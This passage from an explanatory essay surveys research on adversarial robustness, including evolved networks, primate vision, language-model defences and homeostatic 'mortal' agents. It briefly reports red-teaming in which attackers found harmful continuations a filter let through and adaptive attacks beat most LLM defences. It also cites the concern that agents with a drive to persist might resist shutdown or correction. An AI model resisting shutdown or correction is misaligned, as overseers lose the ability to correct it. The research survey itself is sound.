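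Under an attack that takes a single gradient step, the best evolved network kept 55% accuracy and the hand-designed one kept 29%. But an attack of 50 smaller steps reduced the accuracy of all six networks to zero. When the limit applied to the total change to an image instead of to each colour value, one evolved network kept 18% accuracy, while the hand-designed network kept 0.08%. The researchers could not explain the difference.

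Selection had rewarded these networks for accuracy on ordinary images, not for resisting attack. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) made robustness part of the score. They started from NSGA-Net, one of the evolved designs from the earlier study, and ran the search five times, for 100 generations each. In each generation, they trained four new networks on ordinary images for 10 to 30 minutes each. Once the population was accurate enough, they scored networks on ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the single-step attack, giving much more weight to ordinary accuracy.

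The researchers chose the weak attack because a stronger one would have driven every network's score close to zero, leaving no useful differences to select on. Similarly, a disinfectant that kills every cell can't select for resistant bacteria. The search also produced networks that gave the same answer to almost every image. These networks are hard to fool on the few images they get right, so the researchers had to add a rule to penalize them.

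They then trained the best new design and NSGA-Net for longer, first on ordinary images and then, in separate runs, with adversarial training. The first row of the table gives ordinary accuracy. The other rows give the percentage of correctly classified images that the network still got right after an attack.

| Attack | NSGA-Net, ordinary training | NERO-Net, ordinary training | NSGA-Net, adversarial training | NERO-Net, adversarial training |
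|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 93.5 | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| One step, limit on each value | 39.7 | 47.9 | 64.9 | 60.1 |
| 20 steps, limit on each value | 0.0 | 0.1 | 50.8 | 44.7 |
| 20 steps, limit on total change | 0.3 | 8.7 | 64.5 | 72.8 |

Selection made the network better at resisting the attack used for scoring, but not a stronger attack of the same kind. Adversarial training raised accuracy under that stronger attack from about zero to between 45% and 51%. This tests selection only on network layouts, because gradient training set the weights in every case. The new network was about eight times as large as NSGA-Net, so it may have needed more adversarial training than it got.

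The last row is more encouraging for selection because the new design did better than NSGA-Net against changes limited in total size, a type that neither the search nor the adversarial training had used. Adversarial training also protected both networks against these changes, so its protection sometimes extends beyond the changes allowed in training. But the limit was fairly strict, since changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 would produce a total more than three times as large.

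### Monkey neurons and human eyes

Primate vision comes from a long evolutionary history as well as learning, so it might be much harder to attack than a trained network. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* by recording from neurons at 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognizing objects.

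Nobody can compute a gradient through a living brain, so the researchers fitted an artificial network to the recordings and attacked that instead. They showed the monkey the original and altered images for a tenth of a second each, recorded the responses, and used them to improve the network before the next session. Over six days, the attacks became more effective. For each site, the researchers measured

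sensitivity = largest change in response / normal spread of responses across images

The researchers made the same measurement on single units near the output of artificial networks. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an undefended network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained ones. The comparison probably understates the monkey's sensitivity, because the researchers knew the artificial networks completely but had only an approximate model of the brain. Even the smallest image changes they tested affected the neurons, although people who compared the altered and original images could not tell them apart.

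Slightly larger changes to a picture from a site's least preferred category could make the site respond as strongly as it would to a picture from its favourite category.

The monkey may still have seen a dog. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, argued that the brain probably spreads information about an object over many neurons, so each neuron can be easy to disturb while the animal's vision remains reliable. Guo and colleagues had suggested that some later process might correct the errors, but they had not tested whether the monkey could still recognize the objects. Their results are therefore evidence against the idea that evolution made individual neurons unusually robust, but they don't show how robust the whole visual system is.

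People do make mistakes on some altered images. In a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, described in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), accuracy fell by about 10% when people saw altered images for only 60 to 70 milliseconds. The brief display may have left them too little time to check their first impressions. The changes were also large, at up to 32/255 per colour value, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

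*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that image changes designed with ordinary networks barely affected what people saw. When the changes were designed with adversarially trained networks, the largest ones led people to name a different category about 90% of the time. Adversarial training seems to make networks rely on features that people also use, so changes that fool these networks are more likely to fool people.

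But these changes were ten times as large as those used to train the networks. Guo and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker limited to even smaller changes could paste another object into the picture. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes a much stricter test, in which a tiny change to any picture would have to make a person see an object from any chosen category, such as a crocodile in a picture of bananas.

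People seem to resist the tiny image changes that defeat undefended networks, which is probably the best evidence in this field that evolved vision is robust. However, researchers attack people only through imperfect models of human vision, so measurements of human robustness are upper limits, as they are for networks, but looser. Selection by death may not explain the difference, because people also spend years learning to see.

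### Language models

The set of changes an attacker is allowed to make is much harder to define for text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it. Some methods therefore change the numbers that represent the text inside the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that making such changes during training with a method called FreeLB usually improved performance on new data, but this doesn't show that a model can resist an attacker.

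*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) describes an early attempt to use adversarial training against rare disasters. The researchers trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. People then searched for harmful continuations that it would let through, and the researchers added these to the training data. Afterwards, finding a new failure took about twice as long, 26 minutes instead of 13 with a software tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. Performance on ordinary text did not suffer. But people could still find failures within an hour, so the classifier was far from reliable enough for uses where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

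Later defences did badly against attackers who adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models, some of which relied on training against attacks. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. New attackers had beaten the defended versions of KataGo in the same way.

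Compression can also disturb a language model, because it changes the model itself. Companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion weights to shop on a simulated website.

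Small errors matter more to an agent because one wrong step can ruin the whole task. If an agent makes a fatal mistake in 5% of its steps, it completes a 15-step task only 46% of the time.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues add random noise to the model's internal signals during training. Some signals affect the agent's success much more than others, so they receive less noise. The table compares this method with ordinary training, training with equal noise for all signals, and training with changes chosen to do the most damage. It shows the percentage of shopping tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

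| Training | Model unchanged | Random noise in signals | A fifth of internal channels removed | Weights rounded to six bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.0 | 18.7 | 2.3 | 45.2 |
| Equal noise | 50.6 | 17.9 | 0.3 | 39.8 |
| Most damaging changes | 52.3 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 34.9 |
| Noise adjusted to sensitivity | 60.0 | 30.1 | 12.4 | 55.7 |

The adjusted noise helped against every disturbance, including rounding, which the training had not used. The method used gradient training alone, scoring altered versions of one model much as an evolution strategy does. Training on the most damaging changes did worse than ordinary training on all four measures. The researchers found that such changes easily disrupted learning and had to make them smaller to keep the training stable.

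The improvement is limited, since the best agent still failed nearly nine tasks in ten after losing a fifth of its channels. The study also measured only parameter robustness. Qiu and colleagues had predicted that language models trained with an evolution strategy would be harder to attack. Attacking the inputs of Wang and colleagues' agents would be one way to test whether tolerance of random changes helps a model resist attack.

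## Networks that can damage themselves

The researchers who added noise to the shopping agents' signals controlled the damage, so the agents could not prevent it. Man, Damasio and Neven built a network whose own decisions improve or impair its ability to learn. Their experiment tests whether having something to lose helps a system, regardless of what happened to its ancestors.

### The argument from vulnerability

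In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio propose machines with soft, vulnerable bodies that regulate their own condition. They object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, as engineers often do, leaves open whose goals those are. An ordinary robot gets its goals from an engineer, and failing at them does it no harm. A machine with a vulnerable body could judge any action by how it affects that body, even in a situation for which nobody had written a reward. They argue that feelings let animals judge actions this way.

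*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument. An embodied agent's sensors, motors and policy are part of the world, so events in the world can change them. Without effort, the agent drifts towards a state in which it can no longer act. To avoid that state for a long time, it has to keep many future options open. This requires a good model of how its body and surroundings work, and such a model should transfer to new situations better than a habit that suits one task.

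They call an agent mortal only if it can enter a state that no outside reset rescues it from. The end of an ordinary training trial doesn't count as death, because the simulator resets the agent. But an agent can't learn from a state it never leaves, so researchers who want to train a policy on deaths have to copy its weights into a new agent, which amounts to a reset.

Another problem is safety. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. Their paper offers a framework and cites supporting experiments, but doesn't include an experiment of its own.

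### A classifier that changes its own learning rate

Man and colleagues trained a small network to classify images of handwritten digits or articles of clothing. They made its learning rate vulnerable. In the simplest case, one step of gradient training changes the error like this:

new error = (1 − r) × old error

Here r is the learning rate, scaled to suit the task. If r is 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the error. If r is zero, the network never corrects anything. If r is 2.5, each correction overshoots so far that the error changes sign and grows by half. Like body temperature, the learning rate does harm when it is too low or too high.

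In the experiment, the images themselves can raise or lower the learning rate, and the network's classifications guide its decisions about how to regulate it. As a simplified example, suppose that 3s raise the rate, 8s lower it, and the rate is already too high:

1. The network receives an image and classifies it as an 8.
2. It accepts the image, because an 8 would lower its learning rate.
3. If the image is really a 3, the rate rises even further.
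4. The next gradient step uses the new rate, so the mistake affects how well the network learns from then on.

Man and colleagues then introduced *concept shift*, in which the images stay the same but their labels change. For instance, if they swap the labels for 3 and 8, a network that had learned both digits perfectly gets both wrong. It has to unlearn the old labels before it can use the new ones.

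The vulnerable network adapted better to these changes, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed most often. It also performed well when the rate of change varied. Man and colleagues plot the accuracies but do not give the numbers, so the advantage is hard to compare with results from other methods. They say the benefits arise "under certain conditions". Outside those conditions, they claim only that vulnerability "does not necessarily impair" performance.

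Gradient training still sets this network's weights, and nobody removes networks that fail. The result is therefore evidence that stakes help, not that selection does. It also concerns frequent changes, whereas the dispute about death is over rare ones.

### Would an ordinary rule do as well?

A changing learning rate might explain the advantage without any appeal to stakes. Suppose that changes in the task add an amount d to the error at every step:

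new error = (1 − r) × old error + d

The error then settles at d/r, which is 10d when r is 0.1 and 2d when r is 0.5. The faster the task changes, the more a high learning rate helps. When the task is stable, a high rate hurts because the network also adjusts to random noise. So any mechanism that raises the rate after a shift should help most when shifts are frequent, which is the pattern Man and colleagues found. *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift* (2025) uses an equation of this form to analyse a controller that simply raises the learning rate while the error stays large.

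In *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, Tiwari (2025) tested a similar rule on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The agent keeps a running average of how far results fall short of expectations, which Tiwari calls stress. As stress grows, the agent raises its learning rate to as much as six times the base value. After 500 trials, Tiwari tripled gravity and doubled the pole's mass. The agent with the stress rule recovered in 45 trials, while ordinary PPO never did. The stress-rule agent also failed to recover when stress did not affect its learning rate.

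Although this agent is described in emotional terms, mistakes can't damage its ability to learn, because its learning rate never falls below the base value. The comparison with PPO was also uneven. PPO's learning rate had decayed to 0.00001 by the time gravity changed, while the stress rule raised the other agent's to 0.0018, 180 times as high. PPO with a constant learning rate would have been a fairer baseline.

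Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026) provide better evidence in *Learning to Forget*. They trained networks on images of handwritten characters in 47 classes, one image at a time, and shuffled all the labels every 2,500 images. Each network went through 2,000 sets of labels. The table shows average accuracy over the whole run, measured on each image before the network learned from it.

| Training method | Accuracy |
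|---|---|
| Adam | 11.9% |
| Plain gradient descent | 25.8% |
| Gradient descent with a cap on the size of weights | 61.2% |
| Gradient descent with fixed decay in the last layer | 80.1% |
| Gradient descent with adaptive decay in the last layer | 80.7% |

Decay shrinks each weight slightly at every step. The successful fixed rate was about 0.1%, so an old association that wasn't reinforced would shrink to about 8% of its strength by the next shuffle. This makes the network forget at a suitable speed, while the earlier layers keep what they have learned about the shapes of characters. Decay doesn't respond to errors or danger.

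An engineer has to choose the fixed rate well. In another of Ramesh and colleagues' tasks, the worst fixed rate gave more than three times the error of the best. Their adaptive method uses gradients to adjust each weight's decay, and it removed most of the extra error even when it started from the worst rate.

Methods that adapt the learning rate are much older. IDBD, which Richard Sutton published in 1992, learns a separate rate for each weight. Ramesh and colleagues tried it on a task with 20 weights, five of which mattered. One of those five changed sign every 20 steps. IDBD reduced the average squared error from 3.63 to 1.49. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) lists later versions for classification, reinforcement learning and networks with several layers.

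Man and colleagues did not compare their network with Adam, a widely used method that scales the step for each weight. Beating Adam might not have meant much, though, because it did worse than plain gradient descent on the shuffled characters. Fixed decay would be a harder test, but nobody seems to have run it and the vulnerable network on the same task.

A more direct control would be to record the vulnerable network's learning rate at every step, then train a second network on the same images with the same sequence of rates, so that its own choices had no effect on its rate. If the second network learned just as well, the changing rate would explain the advantage, and the first network's vulnerability to its own mistakes would matter only because it changed the rate.

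### Agents that regulate their energy

Other researchers put the need into the reward. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews, an agent has internal variables such as energy, each with a preferred level. The agent earns reward by moving closer to that level:

reward = β × (need before − need after)

Here β is a constant, and the need might be the square of the distance from the preferred level.

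*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) used PPO to train such agents to share food. In one experiment, the Possessor agent could walk along a row of five positions, pick up food at one end, and either eat it or carry it to a trapped Partner at the other end. Each agent's energy fell by 0.003 per step, and food raised it by 0.1. The preferred level was zero, and the trial ended if either agent's energy went below −1 or above 1.

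When the Possessor's reward depended only on its own energy, it did not learn to feed the Partner. Giving it information about the Partner's energy didn't help. In one version, the Possessor learned to infer that energy from outward signals, but the pair still lasted only 342 steps on average. A Partner that starts at the preferred level and gets no food lasts 333 steps, so the Partner was probably just starving. When Yoshida and Man also added half of the Partner's estimated need to the Possessor's own, the pair lasted 2,812 steps.

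The Partner's death ended the Possessor's trial too, so it may seem odd that this had so little effect. The reward formula suggests why. Over a whole trial, the need after one step is the need before the next, so all the terms in between cancel:

total reward = β × (need at the start − need at the end)

If later rewards count as much as early ones, a Possessor that ends the trial well fed earns the same total after 300 steps as after 3,000. Discounting later rewards, as PPO did here, doesn't make a longer life more valuable. A well-fed agent therefore loses hardly any future reward by dying. So an agent can have a need and a fatal limit but little reason to avoid death.

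In a further experiment, both agents moved freely on a field, and an agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move until its partner fed it. This fits Yoshida and Man's definition of vulnerability, in which a poor internal state makes it harder for the agent to look after itself. Again, they learned to feed each other only when each agent's reward included the other's need. These experiments measured helping and did not test whether homeostatic agents cope better with new dangers than agents with ordinary rewards.

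Agents don't always need a separate reward for survival. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe agents that maximize the variety of their future actions and situations. These agents avoid death because it would end that variety. They go straight to food when energy is low and explore when it is high.

### Is a need only another term in the objective?

Critics can point out that a simulated need is just a number that an engineer has programmed the agent to keep small. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) formulates homeostatic regulation as a standard optimization problem, in which the agent minimizes the expected distance from its preferred state. On this view, the answer to Man and Damasio's question about whose goals a machine pursues is still the engineer's, because the engineer chose the preferred state.

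*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) objects on more philosophical grounds that "we fear the cliff because we can die", whereas a reinforcement learning program's estimate of future reward is an arbitrary learned number. The paper argues that such a program can't care whether it takes the best path, though it can calculate that path.

Some advocates reply that a need works differently from an ordinary penalty. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) subtracts a cost for poor internal condition from the reward for the task:

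total reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

It suggests that success at the task may then not make up for severe internal damage. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this. If λ is 10 and the internal cost is 5, the penalty is 50, and any task reward above that outweighs the damage. The framework also lets internal variables change the agent's policy directly, which is harder to describe as a penalty.

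*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) replies that a language model can ignore text describing depletion, or a later instruction can override it, but a depleted battery stops the machine regardless. That is true of any battery-powered machine, including a robot vacuum cleaner. A battery makes a robot more adaptable only if its controller responds well to low charge, and the paper itself requires variables such as charge to be part of the control system.

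The classifier gives the advocates a better answer, because its need is not a term in its objective. Its training step is roughly

new weights = old weights − r × gradient of the error

and the network's earlier choices change r. A penalty added to the error would change the gradient, but only a change in r can stop the network from learning altogether. Still, an engineer wrote this rule too, and it runs inside ordinary gradient training. If vulnerability turns out to help, engineers can add it without selection.

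According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function can capture a set of preferences only if they satisfy five conditions. One of these, continuity, rules out treating death as infinitely worse than every other loss. Goats don't seem to treat death that way either, since they risk it to graze on cliffs.

Researchers can test whether vulnerability improves a machine's behaviour, even though it may be impossible to settle whether the machine cares about its condition. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a simulated world in which low energy weakens an agent's movements or makes them less predictable. Food restores energy but earns no direct reward. The researchers would compare these agents with others whose energy has no effect on their actions. They would also compare moving prey with stationary food, because an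 agent might chase prey for reasons unrelated to energy.
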